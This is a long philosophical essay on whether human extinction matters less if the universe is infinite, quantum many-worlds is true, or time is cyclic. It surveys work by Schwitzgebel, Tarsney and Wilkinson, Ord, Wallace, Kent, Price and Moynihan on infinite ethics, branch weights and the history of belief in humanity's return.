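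Schwitzgebel and Barandes's claim that almost everything we do eventually causes almost everything raises a harder problem. In *Almost Everything You Do Causes Almost Everything* (2021), Schwitzgebel follows a photon that bounces off a raised hand into space. It changes whatever it eventually hits, which changes other things in turn. He and Barandes later argued that, on a straightforward reading of current physics, these effects never stop. In their account, long after heat death, one photon will trip an astronomer's instrument and win her a prize for what she reports, and another will give a diplomat cancer, which will lead to a terrible war.

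Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that standard decision theory breaks down unless we discount the future. He compares giving a million dollars to an effective charity with using the money to burn down the house of a neighbour whose dog is annoying. If the universe is infinite in the way he considers, each act has infinite good and infinite bad effects in the long run, so neither total is defined. Even a 0.1% chance that this cosmology is true makes both expected values undefined. He doesn't think we can cancel the distant effects against each other, because the effects of the gift will include a harm as bad as the fire and the effects of the fire will include a benefit as great as the gift, so the two lists look alike.

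But this argument matches events at one location with events at another, as the pairing of newcomers did. The second principle instead compares the astronomer's prospects if you give the money with the prospects at that same location if you burn the house. These prospects are the same, so the comparison depends only on *m* and *n*, and we don't need the totals that Schwitzgebel shows are undefined.

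However, the probabilities have to match exactly. If the gift had an extra probability of only one in 10^100 of making each of infinitely many distant lives one unit better, those lives would outweigh everything nearby. When we have no reason to expect a difference in either direction, we can reasonably treat the probabilities as equal, though nobody could check that they are.

Schwitzgebel allows that longtermists could reasonably ignore everything after heat death on grounds of ignorance, but he says they would then be discounting the far future. However, a life after heat death still counts in full, and it can be left out of the comparison only because our actions don't change how likely it is to occur.

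His next point is harder to answer. If ignorance justifies ignoring the time after heat death, it may also justify ignoring everything more than a billion years away. Suppose a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but otherwise frightens the survivors into cutting the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. The war would then raise humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years from 13.3% to 14.0%. Schwitzgebel uses this example to argue that we can invent such stories for either side and have no good way to evaluate them, not to recommend war.

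The stories aren't equally believable, though. On his numbers, the survivors would have to stay more cautious for over 5,000 years before the benefit outweighed the initial 5% risk. Predicting that they would takes much more guesswork than predicting that an extinct species will have no descendants.

### When survival could lead to infinitely many lives

Under other hypotheses, we can predict the direction of our effects. In the physicist Lee Smolin's theory of cosmological natural selection, universes give rise to new universes, and our descendants might learn to create them on purpose. Some writers have suggested that a future civilisation could perform infinitely many computations in a finite time, and so simulate infinitely many minds. If we die out this century, we will have no descendants to do either of these things.

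Suppose that infinitely many people, all with lives of value 1, will exist only if we survive, and that we raise the chance of this from 50% to 51%. Each person adds 0.01 to the sum, which grows without limit. The second principle therefore favours the act, and no finite loss could outweigh the gain. Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that infinite effects, where we can compare them at all, tend to strengthen the case for protecting the long-term future.

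The physical limits that Manheim and Sandberg describe make these hypotheses improbable, but that isn't enough to remove them from the calculation. If the increase in probability were one in 10^30 instead of one in a hundred, the sum would still be infinite. To keep the stakes finite, one also needs a reason to ignore tiny probabilities. (If our choices also count as evidence about what our duplicates do, we may affect infinitely many locations without any exotic physics.)

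Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, thinks this should trouble people who became longtermists by taking large numbers seriously. The same reasoning shifts their attention from the finite number of people who could live in our part of the universe to infinite effects. If they want to stop at the finite number, they have to explain why.

### Where the comparison gives out

An infinite future would almost certainly contain some bad lives. Suppose the lives in it alternate between +1 and −1, and we raise the probability of this future from 50% to 51%. The contributions are +0.01, −0.01, +0.01, −0.01 and so on. Added in that order, their running total alternates between 0.01 and 0. But the total grows to infinity if we add two good lives for every bad one, and falls to minus infinity if we add two bad lives for every good one. Both orders still include every life, because there are infinitely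 many of each kind. Since the result depends on the order, we can't use the principle to determine whether the act is better, worse or neutral.

Even if 99 lives in every hundred were good, there would be infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, so we could still make the sum positive or negative. The sum is therefore undefined, and adding the finite 0.06 from the three reachable locations doesn't change that. As a result, a tiny chance of a future with infinitely many good and bad lives could stop us from saying that survival is better than extinction, even if a quadrillion good lives nearby depend on survival.

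We can compare more infinite outcomes if we take account of where the lives are. Bostrom describes a proposal by the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, who suggest that regions of space and time, unlike people, have a natural order. We can then add up the value in a region and see how the total changes as the region grows. If good lives outnumber bad ones 99 to 1 everywhere, the total keeps rising and the future counts as good. If good and bad lives alternate, the total stays near zero and it remains unclear whether the future is good. But some philosophers think that being impartial means ignoring how people are arranged, and without the arrangement we can't tell whether even the 99-to-1 future is good.

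Tarsney and Wilkinson give another hard case, in which our influence on present values affects how equal an infinite future society will be. Its members' welfare levels will alternate either between 2 and 6 or between 3 and 4. The unequal society has the higher average, but half of its members, infinitely many people, would be better off in the other one. How outcomes compare can also depend on whether we treat individuals or places as the locations of value. Suppose a future contains humans with good lives and animals with bad ones, and we could make the humans' lives bad and the animals' lives good. If the locations are individuals, infinitely many gain and infinitely many lose. If they are places, there may be no such conflict, because a human in one outcome may occupy the same place as an animal in the other.

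Carlsmith's essay *On infinite ethics* finds that existing proposals often give no guidance on a great many choices. Some of these gaps may be unavoidable, because principles that are compatible in finite worlds conflict in infinite ones.

### Four impossibility results

Tarsney and Wilkinson list four such conflicts.

1. *Pareto and full anonymity.* The two principles that clashed over the lists of Earths still clash if we weaken the second, so that it favours a world only when every location in it is better off (weak Pareto). The first, full anonymity, looks only at how many locations have each level of welfare. Imagine one person at every whole number of welfare, positive and negative, and give everybody one extra unit. Everyone is better off, but there is still exactly one person at every level.
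2. *Pareto for people and for places.* We can't always say both that a world is better if every person is better off and that it is better if every place and time is better off.
3. *Better prospects and better results.* We can't always say both that an option is better if it raises the expected welfare of every location and that it is better if it replaces every possible outcome with a better one.
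4. *Completeness.* Finite anonymity says that swapping the welfare levels of finitely many locations makes no difference. Any ranking that satisfies this and weak Pareto either leaves some worlds unranked or is impossible to write down as an explicit rule.

An adaptation of a case from Almeida illustrates the conflict between people and places. In one world, infinitely many people start in hell. The first spends one second there, the second two seconds, the third three, and so on, and each then goes to heaven for ever. In a second world, nobody feels anything. Every life in the first world is good overall, so that world is better according to the principle for people. But at any moment only finitely many of its people have reached heaven and infinitely many are still suffering, so the first world is worse at every time. This couldn't happen with a finite population, because adding up the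 lives and adding up the moments would give the same total.

The third conflict arises in a gamble where a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. If that happens on toss *n*, person *n* gains (2n − 1) × 2^n units of welfare and person *n* + 1 loses 2n × 2^n. Person 1 has a 50% chance of gaining 2, an expected gain of 1. Person 2 has a 25% chance of gaining 12 and a 50% chance of losing 4, which is also an expected gain of 1, and the same holds for everyone after them. Yet whenever the coin lands heads, one person loses more than another gains, so the gamble is good for each person in expectation but bad overall in every outcome with nonzero probability.

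None of this affects the case with three reachable locations, where survival is better whether we count people or places. The conflicts matter because they force totalists to give up one of their beliefs. Most proposals keep the Pareto principle and give up full anonymity, so they can't imply that two worlds are equally good just because the same pattern of lives occurs in both.

Economists have tried weakening the Pareto principle instead. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) explains that whether a social welfare function can satisfy both anonymity and a Pareto principle depends on how strong the principle is and which levels of welfare can occur. It considers a version that applies only when all but finitely many generations are better off. This version doesn't help us evaluate extinction if only finitely many locations are at stake, because it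 doesn't require us to prefer the world where they do better.

### What giving up totalism would do to extinction

If these drawbacks are too serious, one could abandon risk-neutral totalism. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider four alternatives and think each weakens the case for giving priority to the far future.

Discounting makes later welfare count for less just because it is later. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts about 1/21,000 as much as a life today, and an endless future of constant value is worth only as much as a hundred undiscounted years. Extinction would still be a very great loss, but losing a billion years would be hardly worse than losing a thousand. Discounting over time doesn't make the total finite if value is spread across infinite space, so we would also have to discount people for being far away.

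On agent-relative views, each person may give special weight to herself and those close to her, or may act on reasons unrelated to the value of outcomes. Extinction is terrible on these views mainly because of what it would do to the people and projects we care about. Such views can support strong efforts to prevent it, but the argument does not depend mainly on the number of possible future lives.

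Narrow person-affecting views count only people who will exist whatever we choose. They therefore exclude future generations, who will exist only if we survive. On these views, human extinction would be about as bad as the early deaths of roughly eight billion people, and a disaster that killed 99% of them would be nearly as bad. Parfit, by contrast, judged extinction to be much worse than such a disaster.

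Ignoring very unlikely outcomes would remove created universes and unlimited computation from the calculation but keep ordinary extinction risks, so a 10% risk of extinction would still count in full. If the rule also covered small changes in probability, it would exclude a policy that cuts the risk by one in a million. Excluding such policies would remove much of the expected-value case for preventing extinction.

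Tarsney and Wilkinson find all four alternatives less plausible than some extension of totalism, although they admit that nobody has yet found the right extension.

### Infinite numbers that register finite changes

Ord's paper offers a different remedy. He argues that ordinary infinity is too crude for ethics, so we should measure value with the hyperreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. Each hyperreal corresponds to an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, … represents an infinite number called ω. Ord values a world by listing its locations, keeping a running total of their value, and treating the sequence of totals as one number.

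In the extinction example, the list starts with the three reachable locations. If we survive, the running totals are 2, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 and so on. From the third place onwards, each total is three more than its position in the list, so the world is worth ω + 3. If we die out, the totals are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the world is worth ω − 3. The difference is still 6, but each world now has its own value. The method can also rank a universe in which 99% of people on each planet are happy above one in which 99% are miserable.

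In *A personal update on infinite ethics* (2026), Schmied wrote that the paper had relieved much of his worry about paralysis. He thinks its drawbacks all come from no longer using one-to-one pairing to measure size, and that we have to give that up anyway if finite changes are to matter.

The main drawback is that order matters. Adding an empty location to the front of the stream 1, 2, 3, … gives 0, 1, 2, 3, …, which is worth ω less. Some running totals also swing back and forth for ever, and their value then depends on an "ultrafilter", a rule that determines which infinite sets of positions count as large. No one can fully specify such a rule. Ord prefers to accept a comparison only if it holds for every ultrafilter. He admits that his ranking is then no more complete than one based on which running total eventually stays ahead.

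A commenter on Schmied's essay gives an example of how much can depend on this, using the streams 1, −1, 2, −2, … and −1, 1, −2, 2, …. With some ultrafilters, both streams are worth zero. Adding a single 0 to the front of each makes the first worth infinitely more than the second with the same ultrafilters.

Generations have a natural order in time, but space has no natural starting point, and Ord says his theory needs substantial further work before it can handle a realistic universe. The theory also does not stop a tiny chance of infinite value from outweighing every finite good. Ord suspects the solution lies in limits on what we can be morally required to do, so that it would sometimes be permissible to choose the worse option.

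If we can affect only finitely many locations, the starting point doesn't change how survival compares with extinction. The running total eventually includes all three reachable locations, and survival is ahead by 6 from then on. With the alternating infinite future, the answer depends on the order in which we list the lives. If we list them as +1, −1, +1, −1, the extra percentage point is worth at most 0.01, so the 0.06 from the reachable locations makes survival better. If we list two bad lives for every good one, the same future makes survival infinitely worse.

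## Extinction in the many-worlds interpretation

According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, other histories exist even if space is finite. They branch off from ours whenever a quantum event has more than one possible outcome. If such events determine whether humanity lasts another century, it will survive in some branches and die out in others. How much this should comfort us depends on how we add up value across branches.

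### One wave function, many branches

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by its wave function, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each state the system could be in. After an hour, the wave function of a radioactive atom may have both a "decayed" part and an "undecayed" part. Schrödinger's equation, which governs how wave functions change, implies that this combination spreads to whatever the atom affects. If the atom is in a box with a cat and a detector that releases poison when the atom decays, the cat ends up both dead and alive. But anyone who opens the box sees either a dead cat or a live one.

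Textbooks usually add a second law, that the wave function "collapses" to a single outcome when someone makes a measurement. In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett III proposed dropping this law. Without collapse, both outcomes occur, so one version of the observer sees a live cat and another sees a dead one.

Once the cat has interacted with the air and light around it, the two parts of the wave function stop interfering with each other, a process called decoherence. Each part then develops almost exactly as if the other didn't exist, and is called a branch, or "world". Qureshi-Hurst (2023), in *The Many Worries of Many Worlds*, explains that the philosopher of physics David Wallace regards branches as patterns in the wave function, much as a tiger is a pattern in its atoms. They are real but have no exact boundaries. Branching also happens outside the laboratory, such as when radiation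 causes a cell to mutate or a chaotic process magnifies a microscopic difference.

The weight of a branch depends on the square of its amplitude. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) gives the weight of outcome *i*, which has amplitude c_i, as

w_i = |c_i|² / Σ |c_j|².

If two outcomes have amplitudes 3 and 1, their weights are 9/10 and 1/10. In standard quantum mechanics, these weights are the probabilities of the outcomes. This is called the Born rule, and experiments confirm it very well. When a branch divides, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the old one.

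Most physicists don't favour the many-worlds interpretation. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,675 people, mostly readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society. The Copenhagen interpretation, the usual textbook approach, was chosen by 35.7% and many-worlds by 11%, fewer than chose either "no opinion" or "other". In a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature*, described in Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, 36% of more than 1,100 researchers chose Copenhagen and 15% chose many-worlds. Only 24% thought their favoured interpretation was correct. Neither survey used a random sample, and the interpretations make broadly the same predictions, so we can't use these figures to decide which is true. But many-worlds has enough support for its consequences to be worth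 working out.

### Adding up value by weight

Suppose the future is worth V if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't, and the risk of extinction is 10%. If there is only one world, the expected value of the future is 0.9V. In the many-worlds interpretation, humanity survives in branches with a total weight of 0.9 and goes extinct in branches with a total weight of 0.1, so the sum of the value in each branch multiplied by its weight is also 0.9V. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% adds 0.01V in both cases, or ten trillion lives if V is a quadrillion lives.

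If there is only one world, a 10% risk of extinction means that we will lose either everything or nothing, whereas with many worlds we are certain to lose a tenth of the branches by weight. A risk-neutral totalist who counts branches by weight will regard the two cases as equally bad.

Our choices also affect more in the many-worlds interpretation than in infinite space, where saving one Earth doesn't change the frequency of survival. Every branch that grows out of the present one lies in our future, so a vaccine programme could raise the proportion of these branches, by weight, in which people survive from 90% to 91%. We can't influence branches that split off from ours long ago, and they belong to the background population.

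The philosopher David Pearce has argued that many-worlds calls for extreme caution. He says that however carefully we drive, we injure somebody in some branch, so we should drive ultra-cautiously to keep the number of such branches low. Vinding, in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, replies that too much caution also does harm by making us less effective at preventing suffering. He adds that a small probability of a terrible outcome is equally worth avoiding whether there is one world or many. If a 0.1% risk of extinction deserves a certain amount of effort in a single world, then extinction in branches carrying 0.1% of the total weight deserves the same amount.

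### Why weight should matter

People in a low-weight branch feel pain as sharply as anyone else, so it isn't obvious why their branch should count for less. The physicist David Deutsch offered an answer in 1999 based on Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. Savage proved that if a person's preferences between gambles are consistent in certain ways, she acts as if she gave each possible state of the world a probability and maximised expected utility. Deutsch replaced Savage's possible states with branches, all of them real (Price 2008, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*). He argued that a rational person must treat branch weights as Savage's agent treats probabilities.

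Wallace (2005), in *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper that he warns readers he may no longer endorse, illustrates the main idea with a bet. A particle decays in one branch and not in the other. You can choose to receive $1,000 if it decays or $1,000 if it doesn't. A moment later, a machine erases every trace of your choice and of what the particle did. Whichever bet you took, there is now one branch where you have the money and one where you don't. The two bets lead to the same final situation, so you should be indifferent between them, and that means giving the two branches equal importance. (In quantum mechanics the final situations are the same only if the branches have equal weight.)

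The argument also extends to unequal weights. Suppose the decay branch has weight 2/3 and the other has 1/3. A further measurement in the decay branch divides it into two branches of weight 1/3 each. The particle has then decayed in two of three equally weighted branches, so decay should count twice as much as no decay. This step assumes *branching indifference*, the principle that it makes no difference whether a branch divides again if everyone in it will get the same thing anyway.

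In *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, Greaves takes the result to mean that we should care about our future branches in proportion to their weights. On this interpretation, a person about to branch doesn't need to be uncertain about anything. She knows that every outcome will occur and has to decide how much each one matters.

Kent (2009) argues in *One world versus many* that a number attached to a branch needn't matter. He imagines powerful beings who simulate a universe, make several continuations of it, and write a number in an inconspicuous place in each. The numbers may add up neatly, but the inhabitants have no reason to care more about a continuation with a larger number. Kent also objects that Wallace requires a complete and exact ranking of options, although branches and their weights are only roughly defined.

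But if weights are as irrelevant as those numbers, that also undermines the case for many-worlds. We believe quantum mechanics because experimental results occur about as often as the Born rule predicts. If weights had nothing to do with what we should expect to observe, those results would give us no reason to accept Everett's theory. Kent believes this problem defeats the theory. He also points out that weights could explain our observations without determining how much we should care about each branch. That is possible, but it would be odd to plan as carefully for outcomes we almost certainly won't see as for those we almost certainly will.

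### Price's objection

Price thinks someone who believes all the branches are real may reasonably care about how good and bad outcomes are spread across them. He imagines a shark has bitten off his right leg. Surgeons offer him a new one, with a small risk that the operation will go wrong, and he accepts. Then he learns that they will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up without it in another ward. He is now much less happy about the operation, and hearing that the other ward is in a branch with very low weight doesn't help.

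Branching ensures that somebody is harmed, whereas an ordinary risk may never harm anyone. A weighted sum allows small gains for many people to outweigh a terrible loss for another, which people often reject. Price also gives the example of a parent who can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Many of us would choose equal shares, even though the other option leaves no child worse off.

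This objection can raise the stakes of extinction. In a branch with a weight of one in a million, people really die, and survivors in other branches don't compensate them. Someone who takes this seriously might accept sacrifices in most branches to protect a few. However, she can't protect every branch, because money spent on preventing pandemics isn't available for deflecting asteroids. She needs a way to compare the losses in different branches, and weight is the obvious measure.

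Kent describes several alternatives to maximising the weighted average. The "Price-Rawlsian", named after Price and the political philosopher John Rawls, judges a choice first by its worst branch, while the "future self elitist" judges it first by its best. Kent applies these rules to a person's future selves, but we can also apply them to civilisations. Suppose one policy leads to extinction, worth 0, in branches with 10% of the total weight and to a future worth 100 in the rest, while another leads to a future worth 80 in every branch. The weighted averages are 90 and 80. The Price-Rawlsian prefers the second policy, and the elitist prefers the first.

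No real policy can guarantee the same future in every branch. If the worst and best possible futures both occur somewhere whatever we do, every policy ties under both rules. Under Kent's tie-breakers, the Price-Rawlsian then minimises the weight of the worst branches, and the elitist maximises the weight of the best. Weight therefore matters to both after all, but neither is mainly concerned with survival. The Price-Rawlsian worries about fates worse than extinction, and the elitist wants the most wonderful futures.

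Kent points out that in a weighted average, a branch with weight 10^−25 and value −10^30 takes 100,000 off the total, which could outweigh everything that is likely to happen. But tiny probabilities of enormous losses cause the same problem in a single world.

### Counting branches instead

If we count every branch equally, regardless of its weight, the future becomes vastly more important than the present. *Ethics in Many Worlds* illustrates this with a toy model in which worlds split every day. Suppose each splits in two, and you can book either a five-hour spa visit today or a two-hour visit in ten days. By then there will be 2^10 = 1,024 worlds, so the later visit provides 2,048 hours of pleasure instead of five.

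If people's lives stayed equally good, each day would contain more value than all the earlier days combined. Delaying extinction by one day would roughly double the value of all history from now on, and a slight improvement in the distant future would justify almost any sacrifice today. The essay adds that the stakes are so much higher if many-worlds is true that even someone who thinks it very unlikely should act as if it were true.

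One reply is that nobody can count branches. In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009), Wallace says that quantum mechanics gives no definite number of them, just as there is no exact number of experiences you had yesterday, though you had many. The essay's answer is that people don't have exact boundaries either, and we can still say that there are more people than before. But the toy model needs a growth rate for the number of branches, and that rate depends on where we draw boundaries that physics leaves vague.

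Wallace also argues that branch counting leads to inconsistent choices. Suppose you will get a reward if a particle's spin is measured as "up", which happens in one of two branches. If somebody then makes another two-outcome measurement in the "up" branch, you get the reward in two of three branches. If you count branches, you should pay for the extra measurement, although the versions of you who get the reward don't care whether it takes place. But Sebens and Carroll observe in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014) that someone who finds it natural to treat branches equally may take the conflict as a reason to doubt Wallace's axioms.

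But counting branches also gives the wrong predictions. If two outcomes have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, counting makes them equally likely, but in experiments the first occurs about 90% of the time.

The other main reply is that the total weight never grows. In the toy model, each of the 1,024 worlds has 1/1,024 of the original weight, so the later spa visit is worth two hours and the visit today is better. The essay's objection is that a mind in a branch with less weight doesn't feel any fainter. One commenter answers that weight is a way of counting experiences, not a feature of them. A utilitarian already multiplies a pleasure by the number of people who feel it, and here she multiplies it by weight.

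Our lives don't become less important in any way that affects our decisions as our branch loses weight. Every option open to us lies in the future of the same branch, so if its weight halves, the value of every option halves and their ranking stays the same.

Branching may not create new worlds. Vinding, following Tegmark, suggests picturing a rope whose strands separate instead of a tree that grows new branches. On this view, the worlds always existed and were exactly alike until they diverged, as duplicates in infinite space do. *Eternalism and Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2025) reports that philosophers disagree about whether worlds split or merely diverge. If they diverge, branching doesn't multiply the number of minds, even for someone who counts worlds equally.

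### Is survival in some branch enough?

Before an interview for her dream job, Qureshi-Hurst told herself, partly as a joke, that she would get it in at least one world. She says that if she hadn't got it in this one, it wouldn't have reassured her to think that another version of her had. Similarly, survival in other branches, like survival on a duplicate Earth, is enough consolation only for someone who just wants intelligent life to exist somewhere.

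It also matters whether a risk varies across branches. Whether a dangerous virus emerges may depend on one mutation, and whether it spreads may depend on who meets whom, so quantum noise can lead to a pandemic in some branches and not in others. But if an asteroid is ten years from hitting the Earth, it is on nearly the same course in almost every branch that starts from today. And if the laws of physics imply that a certain experiment would destroy the planet, that is true in every branch, even if nobody knows it yet.

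A "10% risk of extinction" can therefore mean that humanity will die out in 10% of the branch weight, or that there is a 10% chance it will die out in nearly all of it. The expected loss is 0.1V in both cases, so a risk-neutral totalist finds them equally bad. Someone who wants humanity to survive in a good share of the branches should worry much more about the second case, because in the first humanity still survives in 90% of the weight.

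Even then, humanity will probably survive in some branches of tiny weight through a series of quantum flukes. A person who only wants humanity to survive in at least one branch, however small its weight, will almost certainly get her wish whatever we do, so that wish gives her hardly any reason to act.

### Deciding by quantum coin

Some people who want to reduce existential risk have proposed using quantum randomness to make fixed risks vary between branches. Suppose we have to choose between two strategies for developing a dangerous technology. Each has an independent 50% chance of being safe, and a safe strategy is safe in every branch. If we choose one strategy for all branches, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving. If we let a quantum measurement decide, half the branches by weight follow each strategy, and humanity survives in some branches unless both strategies are unsafe. The chance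 that humanity survives somewhere is therefore 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

| | One strategy everywhere | Quantum coin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some branches survive | 50% | 75% |
| Chance that some branches end in catastrophe | 50% | 75% |
| Expected share of weight that survives | 50% | 50% |

(The table ignores flukes of minute weight.) The coin doesn't change the expected value. There is a 25% chance of survival in all branches, a 50% chance of survival in branches with half the total weight, and a 25% chance of survival in none, which averages to 50%. The coin raises the chance of survival somewhere and the chance of catastrophe somewhere by the same amount. If survival in some branch is good in itself, catastrophe in some branch seems bad in itself too.

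One could aim instead for survival in a reasonable share of the branches, but whether the coin helps then depends on what share counts as reasonable. With the coin, the chance that at least 40% of the weight survives rises from 50% to 75%, while the chance that at least 60% survives falls from 50% to 25%.

Tossing a coin also has a disadvantage if we know anything about which strategy is better. If one has a 60% chance of being safe and the other 40%, choosing the better one saves an expected 60% of the weight. The coin saves an expected 50%, though it raises the chance of survival in at least one branch from 60% to 76%.

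The coin may not be needed. Quantum noise affects how molecules move, and therefore how genes recombine before each person is conceived. Over a century or so, different people will be born in different branches and make different decisions. If people will choose each strategy in some branches anyway, the coin only changes how much weight each strategy gets.

The proposal makes most sense for someone who thinks saving the first half of the weight matters more than saving the second. For example, if she values survival by the square root of the surviving weight, the coin scores about 0.60 and a single strategy scores 0.50. She might compare the situation to a disaster that threatens her whole family, where she especially wants at least one of them to live. But each branch contains its own people, and those in the second half would lose as much by dying as those in the first.

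She might instead value variety. The philosopher Adam Elga has suggested that someone might prefer to be a physicist in some branches and a musician in others. Wallace doesn't share this preference and thinks it rarely matters in everyday decisions. He mentions a harder case, in which someone has to choose which of two civilisations to start on another planet. He finds such examples contrived, but decisions about humanity's long-term future could be a little like this one. Using a quantum coin to decide would then have some appeal if both futures were good, but that appeal doesn't carry over to a mixture of flourishing and extinction.

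### Quantum immortality

In a quantum version of Russian roulette, a quantum measurement determines whether the gun fires. The player dies instantly in some branches and survives in others. Since she can never experience being dead, some people conclude that she should expect to survive every round, an idea called quantum immortality. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, Tegmark accepts it, whereas Wallace, the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosopher David Papineau reject it. Papineau thinks a rational person should take all future branches into account, including those where she is dead.

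The paper defends Tegmark's side with a story about all of humanity. New fusion reactors keep setting off vacuum decay, a change in the state of space that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything before anyone can notice. Nearly all the weight is lost within minutes, again and again, but the survivors live comfortably for decades and gradually stop worrying.

Extinction would still be harmful even if each of these people is right to expect to survive. The paper applies quantum immortality only to what a person should expect to experience, and the Born rule to what will actually happen. If the reactors cause extinction in branches with 99% of the weight, they destroy 99% of the weighted value of the future. Nobody in those branches moves to a surviving one, and the generations who would have lived there never exist.

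The argument is also strongest when death is instant. A pandemic or a famine gives people time to suffer and to see others die. If such a disaster kills nearly everyone, and survival is largely a matter of chance, then your family and friends die in most of the branches where you survive.

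## Cyclic time: from the expected return of humanity to modern cosmology

Duplicates in infinite space and people in other quantum branches exist alongside us. If the universe goes through cycles, other civilisations will also come after us, and the claim of no return is false. Many people believed something like this long before physicists proposed it, and human extinction seldom worried them.

### The principle of plenitude

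In 1936 the historian Arthur Lovejoy gave the name "principle of plenitude" to the old idea that everything that can exist will exist at some time. Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, argues that this idea kept people from taking human extinction seriously until a few centuries ago. They could imagine everybody dying, but not that the loss would be permanent. Humans are clearly possible, so according to the principle they would have to appear again if they disappeared.

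An argument that goes back to Aristotle made this look like common sense. Suppose the world has always existed. If a species could vanish for good, every species would have vanished by now. But animals still exist, so species can't vanish for good. (The argument fails if the world had a beginning, or if new species replace the old ones.) Many believers in plenitude also thought that the cosmos contains as much value as it can, which gave them another reason to expect that any loss would be made up for.

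The Roman poet Lucretius wrote that humankind could perish, but he thought that nature eventually replaces whatever it destroys. About seventeen centuries later, the English scientist Robert Hooke suggested that earthquakes had reshaped the Earth and left some species "quite lost". Moynihan considers this the first clear statement that species die out. Yet Hooke imagined a "preceding learned Age" before the last great upheaval, whose people may have known more than his contemporaries. The astronomer Edmond Halley thought that a comet could kill every living thing, that this had already happened several times, and that people had come back after each disaster.

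By 1750 some writers were less sure that humanity would return. The French surgeon Claude-Nicolas Le Cat described a cycle in which the Earth is ruined and renewed, but left it unclear whether humans would reappear. When a shocked reviewer demanded an answer, Le Cat replied that enough men and animals already lay buried to satisfy the curiosity of the next world's inhabitants, "if there be any". In the 1770s Baron d'Holbach went further, writing that if the Earth were destroyed, our species would disappear with it for ever. But in 1796 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace still expected civilisation to emerge again after a comet strike, though he saw that the small risk of one adds up over long periods.

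Moynihan's most striking case is the geologist Charles Lyell. In the 1830s Lyell knew that many prehistoric species had died out, but he believed they would return when the right conditions did, so that "the iguanodon might reappear in the woods". A theologian, Edward Nares, drew the comforting conclusion for humans: "Here then is no extinction for us". By the late 1850s Lyell had become a friend of Darwin and changed his mind, writing in his private notebooks that the law of extinction must be "the same for Man & Animals". He still expected "more intellectual beings" to follow us, but no longer thought they would be human.

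### Belief and justification

Émile Torres explains the obstacle differently in *Human Extinction* (2023). Torres writes that some Greek philosophers, such as Xenophanes, expected humans to die out completely and then return. Once Christianity had spread through Europe, according to Torres, even a temporary absence of humans became hard to conceive, because people believed that they had immortal souls and that scripture had already described how history would end. Torres dates the main change to the mid-nineteenth century, when Christianity was losing influence among educated people and physicists concluded that the Earth would one day become too cold for life. Moynihan dates it about a century earlier.

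The two histories overlap, since Torres also counts the Great Chain of Being, a doctrine closely related to plenitude, among the obstacles. But if Torres is right, most Europeans would have dismissed extinction whatever they thought about cycles. Hooke, Halley and Nares all lived in a Christian society, so it is hard to tell which belief reassured them. Lyell is better evidence, because his confidence faded along with his belief in return. However, he accepted evolution at about the same time, and he never quite gave up hope of successors.

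It's therefore plausible, though not proven, that people worry less about extinction when they expect humanity to return. But that wouldn't make them right to worry less. Humanity may not return, or its return may not make up for the loss.

The first mistake does not settle the matter, though modern readers can too easily assume it does. Moynihan ends his discussion of Lyell by saying that we have no good reason to be nonchalant about our return, and cites the astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver, who thinks human-like intelligence is peculiar to our species. That is a reason to doubt that evolution *on Earth* would produce it again. But with enough planets or cycles, something that happens on only one in a trillion trillion planets will still happen again.

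The idea of plenitude, that everything possible happens, has returned as a claim in physics. Knobe and colleagues begin their paper with the Greek philosopher Diodorus Cronus, who held that everything possible either is happening now or will happen later. They think he was essentially right, if "possible" means physically possible. Unlike most earlier believers in plenitude, they don't think the universe is arranged to contain as much value as it can, and on their view every possible disaster also happens somewhere.

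### Exact and varied recurrence

The Stoics, a school of Greek and Roman philosophers, taught that fire periodically consumes the world, which then forms again and repeats exactly the same events. In each cycle Socrates marries the same woman and drinks the same poison. Friedrich Nietzsche revived the idea in the 1880s. Knobe and colleagues note that he presented it in his published works only through fictional characters. Some scholars think he believed it literally, while others think he meant that we should live as though everything we do will recur forever.

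The French revolutionary Louis-Auguste Blanqui described a more varied kind of recurrence in *Eternity by the Stars*, which he wrote in prison and published in 1872. He argued that nature has only about a hundred elements, which can combine in only finitely many ways, so in endless space and time every combination must repeat, including the Earth. Variations of the Earth repeat too, and on some of them Napoleon wins the battle of Waterloo. Most modern cyclic models resemble Blanqui's picture more than Nietzsche's, because each cycle starts in a similar state and random events then make it unfold differently.

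The two kinds of recurrence have opposite effects on the stakes of a choice. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, each with one civilisation like ours, and a cycle's future is worth V if its civilisation survives and nothing if it doesn't. Under varied recurrence, suppose 600 of the other 999 civilisations survive.

| | We survive | We die out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recurrence | 1,000V | 0 | 1,000V |
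| Varied recurrence | 601V | 600V | V |

Nietzsche called the thought of recurrence "the greatest weight". If history repeats exactly, everyone in our position makes the mistake that kills us, so nobody else will avoid it. If the cycles vary, some civilisations survive and others don't, whatever we choose. We then decide the fate of one civilisation, just as we would if there were no other cycles.

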